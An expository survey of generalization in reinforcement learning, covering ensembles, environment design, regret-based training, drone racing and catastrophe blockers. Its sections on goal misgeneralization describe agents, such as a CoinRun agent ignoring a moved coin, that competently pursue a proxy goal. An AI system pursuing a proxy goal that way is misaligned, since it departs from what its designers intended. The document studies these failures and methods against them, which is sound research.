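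A deterministic agent without memory always chooses A. In the 40% of levels where the exit is behind B, it tries A again and again and never solves the level.

An agent without memory can avoid this by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability q on each try, it needs 1/q tries on average when the exit is behind A and 1/(1 − q) when it is behind B. The expected number of tries is

$$T(q) = \frac{0.6}{q} + \frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

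This is lowest when the probabilities of A and B are in the ratio √0.6 to √0.4, so that q ≈ 0.55. The minimum is (√0.6 + √0.4)² ≈ 1.98 tries.

An agent with memory can do better by trying A first, then B if A fails. It needs one try in 60% of the levels and two in the other 40%, so it averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 tries.

| Policy in a new level | Levels never solved | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
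| Always A | 40% | No finite average |
| A or B with equal probability | None | 2.00 |
| A with probability 0.55 | None | 1.98 |
| A, then B | None | 1.40 |

None of this shows up during training, where the agent always opens the right door on its first try. Even a network with memory therefore gets no training in what to do after a failed first try.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent had to guess each picture's category and lost 1 point for each wrong guess, up to 20 guesses per picture. It trained on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. Two other agents had the same training score but did better on new pictures. One switched to random guesses after a first mistake, and the other, which did better still,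 worked through the categories from most to least likely.

As in the corridor, memory helps only because the agent gets a second try. If the first wrong door killed the agent, the problem would be ordinary classification, and the agent could do no better than choose A and survive 60% of the time.

A policy that is optimal in training can be unsafe even when it is very likely to be optimal at test time. For example, an action might earn 1 per step in 90% of the possible environments and lose 19 per step in the rest, while doing nothing always earns 0. Taking the action is optimal with probability 0.9, but its expected value is 0.9 − 1.9 = −1 per step. An agent that flips a coin between acting and doing nothing loses half as much on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such cases exist however unlikely the bad environments are, as long as the penalty is large enough.

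In another of their constructions, one action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and another action does the reverse. If the environments are equally likely, each action has an expected value of −0.5, so the best policy without memory is to do nothing. Doing nothing isn't optimal in either environment, so combining the optimal policies for each could never produce it.

### Why randomness helps, and where it doesn't

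This theory offers an explanation for one of the 2018 results on CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and tried several remedies from supervised learning, including random colored patches over the image and penalties on large weights. All of them helped, but making the agent's actions or the game more random during training helped most. An agent that would otherwise keep repeating the same wrong action can get unstuck by acting a little randomly.

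The randomness has to be in the right place, though. Suppose an agent must make ten left-or-right choices in a row, and the goal is equally likely to be at the end of ten lefts or ten rights. After a failure, it starts again. Without memory, the best policy is to choose the first direction at random and then keep to it, which succeeds in half of the attempts. If the agent also takes the wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, its success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. A method that adds the same amount of randomness everywhere can't make the first choice random without making the later ones random too.

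### Ensembles as a measure of uncertainty

An agent therefore needs to estimate where its training leaves it uncertain. A common approach is to train several networks separately and compare their choices. The networks should agree where the training levels determine the right action, and are likely to choose differently where the levels don't.

Ghosh and colleagues built a method called LEEP on this idea. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. To combine them, LEEP takes the highest probability that any policy gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the two-door example, suppose three policies give A a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives 0.95 to B. Averaging would give A a probability of 0.73, while LEEP gives each door 0.5. If all four policies give A a probability of 0.95, so does LEEP. Training also penalizes each policy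 for departing from the combined policy, which discourages differences that bring no reward.

LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network. LEEP's score did not fall in this way. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less.

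In a maze, however, random actions search poorly because many of the steps undo each other. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network to explore. At each step, it received a reward for reaching a view unlike those it had already seen in the episode. In Maze, the network learned to visit every reachable part and avoid the goal, since reaching the goal would end the episode.

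This exploration behavior worked almost as well in new levels as in familiar ones. With 200 training levels of Maze, the exploration score had a generalization gap of 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for an agent trained to reach the goal. The gaps in Jumper were 8.5% and 27.5%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorize because a policy trained without the game's rewards can't contain information about them. That would fit the bound from Bertran and colleagues, in which a policy with less information about its training levels has a smaller gap. But an exploring agent could still memorize the walls, and Zisselman and colleagues leave open why it doesn't seem to.

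Their method, ExpGen, combines this explorer with an ensemble of ten ordinary agents. If enough of the ten choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. If not, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps and brings the agent to a different place, where the ensemble may agree. The number is random because the agent could otherwise get stuck moving back and forth between a place where the ensemble agrees and one where it doesn't.

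The table shows average scores on new levels after training on 200 levels. IDAAC, an earlier method, trains its policy to ignore details irrelevant to playing the game.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
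| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

In Maze and Heist, a level's layout determines the solution, so the agent can't ignore what varies between levels. ExpGen improved greatly on PPO in both, while IDAAC helped little or not at all. In BigFish and Plunder, ignoring irrelevant details mattered much more, and ExpGen with PPO was far behind IDAAC. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC kept most of the advantages of each, but no method did well on Dodgeball. ExpGen trains eleven networks where PPO trains one, so some of its improvement may come from extra computation.

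LEEP's results look worse here than in its original paper, which tested only four games. On StarPilot's training levels, LEEP scored 5.3 and PPO scored 29.0, so LEEP's main problem there was failing to learn the game. One possible reason is that LEEP splits its experience among four policies, while PPO trains one policy on the same total amount.

Agreement within an ensemble doesn't guarantee that the networks are right. All ten of ExpGen's agents train on the same 200 levels, and if those levels share a misleading feature, such as a coin that is always at the far right, all ten may learn to rely on it. Exploring when the agents disagree is also reasonable only if mistakes are harmless. Zisselman and colleagues warn that in some domains a wrong action can lead to disaster. They suggest adding a second ensemble that estimates how good each action is, so that the agent can rule out actions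 the ensemble agrees are bad.

### What the generalization gap measures

These experiments support Kirk and colleagues' warning against reporting the generalization gap alone. In Miner, PPO scored 11.3 in training and 7.8 on new levels, a gap of 3.5. LEEP scored 1.9 and 1.1, and its gap was only 0.8 because it had hardly learned to play.

Adding training levels can also shrink the gap by lowering the training score, as it did in the corridor. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, Cobbe and colleagues increased the number of training levels from 100 to 1,600. The gap fell from 11.8 to about 1.5. About a third of that decrease came from the training score dropping from 14.0 to 10.4.

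The training and test scores also have to be comparable. For PLR, a method that chooses which training levels the agent replays, Zisselman and colleagues list StarPilot scores of 2.6 in training and 27.9 on new levels. An agent is unlikely to score ten times as high on unfamiliar levels as on familiar ones, so the two scores were probably measured differently.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) proposes comparing both scores with the score from pressing buttons at random on the same levels. He trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and tested each agent both by drawing its actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The table shows the results on new levels for five of the games.

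| Game | Random play | Action drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the same trained network scored either five times as well as random play or worse than random play, depending on how it chose its actions. The two-door example suggests why this could happen. An agent that picks door A with probability 0.55 eventually solves every level, but one that always takes its most probable action never opens door B. Keshari suggests that the agent similarly keeps repeating a failing course of action, though he didn't test this directly. He did test another explanation, that several of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects and so split the probability of a good move. Merging those actions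 didn't improve the scores.

After 25 million steps, Keshari's agents scored about the same as random play on new Heist levels (3.00 against 3.15), but much higher on the training levels (6.94 against 3.54). The gap of 3.94 between their scores on training and new levels therefore mostly measures how well they had learned the training levels. A method that narrowed this gap by making training less successful would be no improvement. Compared with the same random-play score on new levels, PPO's 2.4 in the ExpGen comparison is probably no better than chance and ExpGen's 7.4 is well above it, although the two studies tested agents under different conditions.

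Beating random play is a low bar. An agent trained with its view blanked out can learn a fixed habit, such as always moving right, and in most of these games such an agent beats random play. Keshari's agents did no better than these blind agents in Dodgeball and only slightly better in CoinRun.

Keshari also examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven test on new levels, and all eleven sample actions from the policy when testing their PPO-style agents. In nine, the test code doesn't set this choice explicitly but inherits it from a default setting or the training code. He doesn't claim that any published result is wrong. His own agents trained briefly, most for 8 million steps, and reached only about a fifth of the benchmark's normalized scale on new levels. Well-trained agents usually put more probability on a single action, so the choice between the two rules should matter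 less for them.

### Which changes a learned model can't handle

Changing the seed in Procgen can change several things at once, so you can't tell from a drop in score which change the agent couldn't handle. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, study this question in a much simpler setup with *world models*, networks that predict the result of an action and that an agent can use for planning. They distinguish changes to the rules, such as what an action does, from changes to the physical setting, such as where the walls are. If the rules stay the same, a world model should in principle keep working without further training.

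They trained two kinds of model in one room of a four-room gridworld and tested their predictions in the other rooms, where the rules were the same. The outcome depended mostly on how the models received their observations:

| Observation | Prediction in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| Global position and direction | Error rose, especially far outside the training range |
| Distances to nearby obstacles | Error stayed much more stable |
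| Both | In between |

Suppose the training room covers positions 1 to 8. The rule that a step to the right increases the position by one fits all the data, but so does the rule that the position never goes above 8. Only the first rule holds in the next room, where positions go above 8. An agent that observes its distance to the walls instead of its position avoids this problem, because a wall two cells away looks the same in every room.

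Mesbah and Wu call the distance version an optimistic reference, since they chose an observation that barely changes when the agent moves to another room. The combined version is closer to real observations, such as camera images, which mix useful information with details specific to one place. One of the two models, TD-MPC, learns its own internal summary of its observations, but this did not solve the problem, since a simple readout trained on the summaries from the first room didn't always work in the others. The study measured prediction errors rather than rewards, and an agent with a poor model may still reach its goal if the errors don't affect its choices.

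## Choosing the training environments, and the goal the agent learns

An agent that trains in only one room of a gridworld can't learn whether positions also end at 8 in other rooms. Training in a second room would show whether they do. Designers usually can't include every environment an agent might meet, so they must choose which ones to use and how often the agent trains in each. These choices affect both how well the agent performs in new environments and which goal it pursues there.

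### What domain randomization optimizes

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over randomly drawn environments, so each environment counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose a walking robot trains on floors whose friction varies evenly from 0.2 to 1.0, and that it falls if it walks fast on a floor with friction below 0.25. Those slippery floors make up 1/16 of its training. If walking fast adds 0.1 to the return on every other floor and costs 1 on the slippery ones, it changes the average by

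$$\tfrac{15}{16}(0.1) - \tfrac{1}{16}(1) \approx +0.03$$

A policy that can't tell the floors apart does best by walking fast, even though it falls on every slippery floor. If the designer narrows the range to 0.2–0.6, slippery floors make up 1/8 of training, and walking fast now lowers the average by about 0.04. The robot trained on the narrower range is safer on slippery floors because they make up a larger share of its training.

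### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

Whether a test is hard depends on where its environments lie relative to the training ranges. Kirk and colleagues distinguish several cases, which apply when the context consists of adjustable parameters. Suppose a robot carries loads across floors of varying friction:

| Training environments | Test environment | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
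| Every combination of 1–5 kg and friction 0.2–0.6 | 2 kg, friction 0.3 | Interpolation |
| 1–5 kg at friction 0.2 only, and friction 0.2–0.6 with 1 kg only | 2 kg, friction 0.3 | New combination of familiar values |
| Either of the above | 8 kg, friction 0.2 | Extrapolation in one feature |
| Either of the above | 8 kg, friction 0.9 | Extrapolation in both features |

The top two rows have the same test environment. In the second row, the robot has carried 2 kg and has crossed floors with friction 0.3, but never both at once, so it could have learned one adjustment for weight and another for friction without learning how the two interact.

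The HyperZero experiments mostly tested interpolation. The cheetah given separate descriptions of its goal and its physics was tested on new combinations of the two, and the robots that faced winds twice as strong as in training had to extrapolate. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about performance on the others.

When the context is only a seed, as in Procgen, a researcher can't set up these tests and can choose only how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues note that if an agent trains on all the seeds except a few held back for testing, the test shows little more than whether the agent memorized its levels.

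### Training where regret is high

Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed distribution, so late in training the agent spends much of its time on levels it has already mastered. *Regret-based environment design* changes the distribution as the agent learns. A second program, the *adversary*, looks for levels where the agent's return is far below the best possible return.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested two such methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥), keeps a list of levels of fixed length and alternates between two activities:

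1. It generates a batch of new levels at random, runs the current policy in them without training, and estimates the regret in each. Levels with high estimates replace those with the lowest estimates on the list.
2. It draws levels from the list, trains the policy on them, and updates their regret estimates. Levels that the agent has now mastered drop off the list over time.

ACCEL, the more advanced method, also makes small random edits, such as moving a wall, to the levels it has just used for training, and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. It can therefore produce many variations on a difficult level that random generation would rarely find.

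Regret is high in levels that some policy could solve but the current one doesn't. If a wall blocks the only path to the goal, regret is 0 because every policy, including the best one, gets a return of 0. An adversary that looked for the lowest return instead would keep choosing that level, although the agent can learn nothing from it.

The difficulty is that regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The general-purpose estimate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used replaces it with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level:

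$$\widehat{\text{regret}} = (\text{highest return so far in this level}) - (\text{average return of the current policy})$$

This estimate of regret can be too low or too high. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, the highest return so far is 1. An agent that reliably opens one chest then has an estimated regret of 0, although its true regret is 2, and the adversary drops a level where the agent still has a lot to learn. If a level instead gives a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does, the highest return is soon 1 and the average stays at 0.5. The estimated regret therefore stays at 0.5, and the agent keeps training on a level where it cannot improve.

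### Racing drones on unseen tracks

In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a racing drone to fly through a series of gates. Their method replaces a training track when the agent's reward on it stops changing. It doesn't estimate the best return, because calculating the fastest possible lap for every track would have taken too much computation.

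The drone trains on 96 simulated tracks in parallel. For each track, the method takes the last 600 rewards and computes their rank correlation with time, ρ, which is near 1 if rewards are rising steadily, near −1 if they are falling, and near 0 if they are flat. It then replaces the track with probability

$$p_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\,\rho^2}$$

At ρ = 0.5, this is about 0.4%, so the track almost certainly stays for the next round. At ρ = 0.1 it is 9%, and at ρ = 0 the track is always discarded. A second version of the rule, with a Kalman filter to estimate the slope of the reward curve, worked about equally well. Both rules also discard a track on which the agent is stuck, because the reward is flat there too, whereas an accurate regret estimate would keep it.

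A generator makes each new track by drawing a smooth closed curve through random points and placing gates along it, which guarantees at least one smooth path through all the gates.

Green and colleagues tested the finished policy in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 flights per track and no fine-tuning. It completed a lap without crashing in 69.8% of flights. A version that used camera images and some information about its own motion did so in 60.8%. An earlier method, Environment as Policy, succeeded in 2.4%, even with its thrust limited to help it generalize, and policies trained on a single track never succeeded. The table shows lap times in seconds on four human-designed tracks. Each specialist policy was trained on the track where it was timed.

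| Track | One policy for all tracks, simulated | Specialist, simulated | Environment as Policy, simulated | One policy for all tracks, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 4.75 | 3.27 |
| BigS | 4.51 | 4.10 | 7.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 2.34 | 4.94 | 3.51 |
| SplitS | 5.14 | 4.70 | Crash | 5.28 |

The general policy's laps took about 18% longer than the specialists' on average. (Green and colleagues give 14.5%, which is the difference as a share of the slower time.) On the real drone, the general policy completed every lap on all four tracks.

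The specialists each seem to have memorized one flight path. When the researchers added a gate to a specialist's own track, directly on its usual path, the drone flew through the gate and then crashed.

Green and colleagues tested which parts of the method contributed to the general policy's performance, scoring each policy by dividing success by lap time and averaging over tracks. Placing gates at random, instead of along a smooth curve, cut the best score in half, from 0.165 to 0.081. The switching rule had a smaller effect, raising the score by about 10%, from 0.100 to 0.111, in tests without a penalty on large network weights. Switching tracks at random in those tests lowered the score by 3%. The weight penalty apparently accounted for most of the remaining difference between 0.111 and 0.165. Adding memory lowered the score by 13%, probably because the policy already received the drone's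 motion and the positions of the next two gates.

The headline comparison, a score 7.4 times that of Environment as Policy, is harder to interpret. Environment as Policy scored 0.022 and succeeded in only 2.4% of flights. If both numbers came from the same runs, its laps would have taken about one second, so they presumably came from different runs.

These results are strong evidence of interpolation. Of the 40 test tracks, 31 came from the same generator as the training tracks, and Green and colleagues say they have not yet studied unfamiliar families of tracks, moving gates or new obstacles. The simulated failure rate of 30% is also high for a machine that a single crash can destroy.

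### Environments written by a language model

A track generator can only produce the kinds of tracks its designer had in mind. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, used a language model, GPT-5.2, to write new environments as Python programs. The same model also wrote the policies as programs, so COvolve selects policies by their returns but doesn't train a neural network. Each round has four steps:

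1. The language model writes several variations on the current policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. COvolve runs every policy so far in every environment so far and records the success rates.
3. It calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest average success rate in any environment is as high as possible.
4. The language model writes several variations on the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the one where this mixture of policies does worst.

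The third step protects against forgetting. Suppose policy 1 succeeds 100% of the time in environment A and 20% in B, while policy 2 succeeds 40% of the time in A and 90% in B. An agent that always uses policy 2 has a worst case of 40%. If it draws policy 1 with probability 0.38 at the start of each episode and policy 2 otherwise, it succeeds about 63% of the time in both environments. This is a Nash equilibrium between the side that picks policies and the side that picks environments.

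COvolve started with empty grids and produced mazes with several locked doors that had to be opened in order. In a driving simulator, it turned empty streets into traffic with erratic drivers. The language model failed when writing a policy for the hardest environment directly, which suggests that the intermediate environments were useful.

Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the policies in standard environments that COvolve had not generated. In three mazes, the mixture and the newest policy alone both succeeded every time. In an unseen town in the driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71 and the newest policy 0.62, a small difference for an experiment with only two runs. The test mazes were much simpler than those COvolve had generated, so the maze results show that training on hard mazes carried over to easier ones, which is less demanding than transfer from easy mazes to hard ones.

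COvolve's adversary minimizes return instead of maximizing regret, so it can produce environments that are impossible to solve, for example by blocking the agent's path. To prevent this, Sygkounas and colleagues restricted the language model to helper functions that guarantee a solution. They suggest using regret in future work, which could reduce the need for these hand-written rules.

### The coin that moved

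An agent can perform well on thousands of varied levels and still have learned something its designer didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, then tested it with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

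Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent remains competent in the new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one in training. They contrast this with capability failures, such as getting stuck or walking into an enemy. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same behavior, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it learned, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

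The agent still gets some coins by accident because many lie on its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way. Success rates alone can therefore make an agent that ignores the coin look moderately good at collecting it.

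When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Adding more of the original levels would not have helped, since the coin was at the end in all of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere else. These agents extrapolated to new coin positions because even small variations in position separated the coin from the end of the level.

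A little variation in the training environments isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner still used the location as a guide, and they stopped relying on it only when the region was quite large.

Two more experiments separated other pairs of goals:

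- An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether color or shape was what mattered.
- Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

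To distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with bad habits, Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's behavior, that it is maximizing some reward function or that it is following an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and the reward-maximizing explanation makes the observed behavior more probable. They calculated these probabilities in a small gridworld. In the larger games, they relied on a plausible description of what the agent was doing, and they acknowledge that other descriptions may fit. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests favored "move right".

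### Why average return permits the wrong goal

The 2% result leaves open how many such levels an agent needs, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied mathematically. They compare a *true goal*, such as reaching the coin, with a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the end of the level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. In their setting, distinguishing levels make up a small share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets later.

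Suppose that α is 1%, and that a policy gets a return of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The table compares three policies:

| Policy | Average training return | Largest regret in any level | Return when every new level is distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs to the end | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the coin but fails 3% of the time | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Goes to the coin and never fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

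The policy with the wrong goal gets a higher average return than the slightly clumsy policy with the right goal. Training would have to get within 0.01 of the maximum return to rule out the proxy, and in practice it often stops further away than that.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the highest average return. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in the new levels and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

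This theorem shows that average return permits the wrong goal, but not how likely training is to produce it. That likelihood depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

The alternative is to minimize the largest regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{c}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c)\Big]$$

The maximum is taken over all levels, regardless of how often each one occurs, so the policy that always runs to the end has a maximum regret of 1 however few levels expose it.

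The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the smallest possible largest regret is also within ε of the best true return on any distribution of the levels, provided that the policy observes the whole level. One policy can then be optimal in every level, as Irpan and Song's principle requires, so the minimum is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of them.

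When part of the level is hidden, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. In the corridor with a hidden goal, that unavoidable regret is 0.5 per episode, so the guarantee is weak.

Maximizing the lowest return offers no comparable protection, because if one level is impossible, every policy has a lowest return of 0, whether or not it collects coins.

### Where the trained agents fell short of the theorem

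Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three gridworlds. In one, cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze, and in another it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of the keys and chests environment. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, added runs at 0% and 100%, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

With domain randomization, the agent reliably pursued the true goal only when the share reached about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, but 1% was enough in the maze with the dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

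Regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some with fewer. As the theory predicts, distinguishing levels had high regret while the agent ignored the cheese, so the adversary chose them much more often than random generation would have.

The theorem guarantees success at any share, but the agents didn't achieve that. One reason is that PLR⊥ can only replay levels that random generation has already produced. Random generation may produce very few distinguishing levels at a share of 1 in 100,000, and it produces none at zero. ACCEL can make more distinguishing levels by editing one it already has, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong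 goal even at a share of zero.

The other reason is poor regret estimates. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the general-purpose estimate did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by chance, and the highest return so far is a poor estimate of the best possible return. ACCEL's edits seem to have worsened the problem by leading the adversary toward more levels with misleading estimates. When a program solved each level exactly and supplied the true best return, ACCEL succeeded in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, but no such program exists for most real problems.

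The approach also requires the reward to be correct in the levels that distinguish the goals. An adversary might produce a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, but someone still has to decide which of them should earn the reward. Neither the theorem nor the adversary can help if the simulator can't represent the situations that separate the goals.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Environment design changes the training levels over time, so the order in which an agent trains on them could also affect its goal. Brown and Young (2026) studied a simple version of this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second object. After training, the researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per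 pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

Agents chose fairly consistently between objects they had never seen together. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced these choices more than color. After the second stage of training, agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them.

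They explain these results with a model in which an agent assigns a value to each feature, and an object's value is the sum over its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, let that level be 4, let all values start at 0, and let all features be equally easy to learn:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
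| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training only needs to add another 2, split between "red" and "ring". This raises "red", the feature both stages share, to 3. "Ring" ends up at 1, half of what it would have reached if the agent had trained only on red rings. Given a black cross and a black ring, this agent would prefer the cross, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching rings. If the two stages were swapped, it would prefer the ring. Brown and Young observed each of these effects in their agents.

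The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the choices of agents with two stages well. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used one kind of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

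If the same effects occur in games like CoinRun, adding levels with a moved coin late in training may work less well than including them from the start. An agent that already values the end of the level gets most of its reward by going there, so later training may leave that preference partly intact. Brown and Young didn't test this. Their second stage replaced the old goal completely, whereas an adversary that finds high-regret levels would keep returning to the ones where the old preference fails.

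## Catastrophes in unseen environments

An agent that has learned the right goal can still die before reaching it. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that always heads for the coin may misjudge a jump and land in lava. Kenton and colleagues studied such dangers and counted *catastrophes*, outcomes that are unacceptable even once, separately from harmless failures such as running out of time.

Their test is mild, since only the starting layout changes between environments. Lava looks the same and kills in every one, so the agents have to cope with new arrangements of familiar things, but not with stronger winds or unfamiliar cars.

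### Lava in a small gridworld

The first experiments used Reveal, the small map that the agent uncovers through a 3×3 view, and a version called Full, in which the agent sees the whole map at once. Each map has one goal, worth 1, and one lava cell, worth −1. Running out of time earns 0.

The baseline algorithm, DQN, trains a network to estimate the return that will follow each action. At test time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues trained DQN agents for a million episodes on sets of up to 1,000 environments. Even the agents trained on 1,000 stepped onto lava in some new environments. When they failed to reach the goal, they often died rather than running out of time.

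Agents in Full solved more of the unseen environments than agents in Reveal, but both had similar rates of catastrophe. Hidden parts of the map therefore explain some of the failures to find the goal, but apparently not the catastrophes. If the 3×3 view is centered on the agent, it always shows the neighboring cells, so the agents in Reveal were stepping onto lava they could see.

The network design may be partly responsible. The gridworld agents used fully connected networks, which treat every pixel as a separate input, so what an agent learns about lava in one cell does not automatically transfer to other cells.

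An ensemble of nine DQN networks, trained separately from different starting weights, reduced the number of catastrophes. It chose the action with the highest average estimate. In one example, the agent stood next to lava and one network gave the fatal step the highest estimate, but another action had a higher average across the nine. Most of the other modifications that Kenton and colleagues tried also led to fewer deaths than plain DQN, including when there were very few training environments.

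### Blocking dangerous actions

One of these modifications was a *blocker*, a separate network that vetoes actions it classifies as catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues had trained a blocker in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent play the video game Pong and prevented catastrophic actions, and the blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions. The agent mastered the game without a catastrophe. The same blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. However, all of these agents played Pong, so the experiment shows that a blocker can transfer to new agents but doesn't test whether it can transfer to new environments.

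Kenton and colleagues used a simulator in place of the person. They stored every state and action from training, with a label for whether a catastrophe followed immediately, and trained the blocker to predict the label. In a new environment, the agent and the blocker choose an action together:

1. The agent proposes the action with the highest estimated return.
2. The blocker estimates the probability that this action is catastrophic.
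3. If the probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5, the agent proposes its next-best action.
4. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

Adding the blocker to DQN made catastrophes rarer. But with more than 100 training environments, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new environments than DQN alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker raised too many false alarms. For example, if the only route to the goal passes next to the lava and the blocker wrongly rejects a step along it, the agent can't reach the goal. If the blocker wrongly rejects even 2% of safe actions, independently at each step, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 15% of eight-step routes.

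In the gridworld, a missed danger kills the agent while a false alarm only prevents a success, so accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangers may be worthwhile. A designer can adjust this tradeoff by moving the threshold.

### Why a jump is harder than a step

For their second set of experiments, Kenton and colleagues simplified CoinRun so that lava was the only obstacle and agents could learn the game in 10 million steps. They used the PPO algorithm to train five agents on each of four training sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They then combined each group of five, either by majority vote or by averaging the outputs that determine the action probabilities.

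Neither combination significantly reduced catastrophes compared with the average single agent, though both did slightly better with 10 training levels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, did worse than the baseline.

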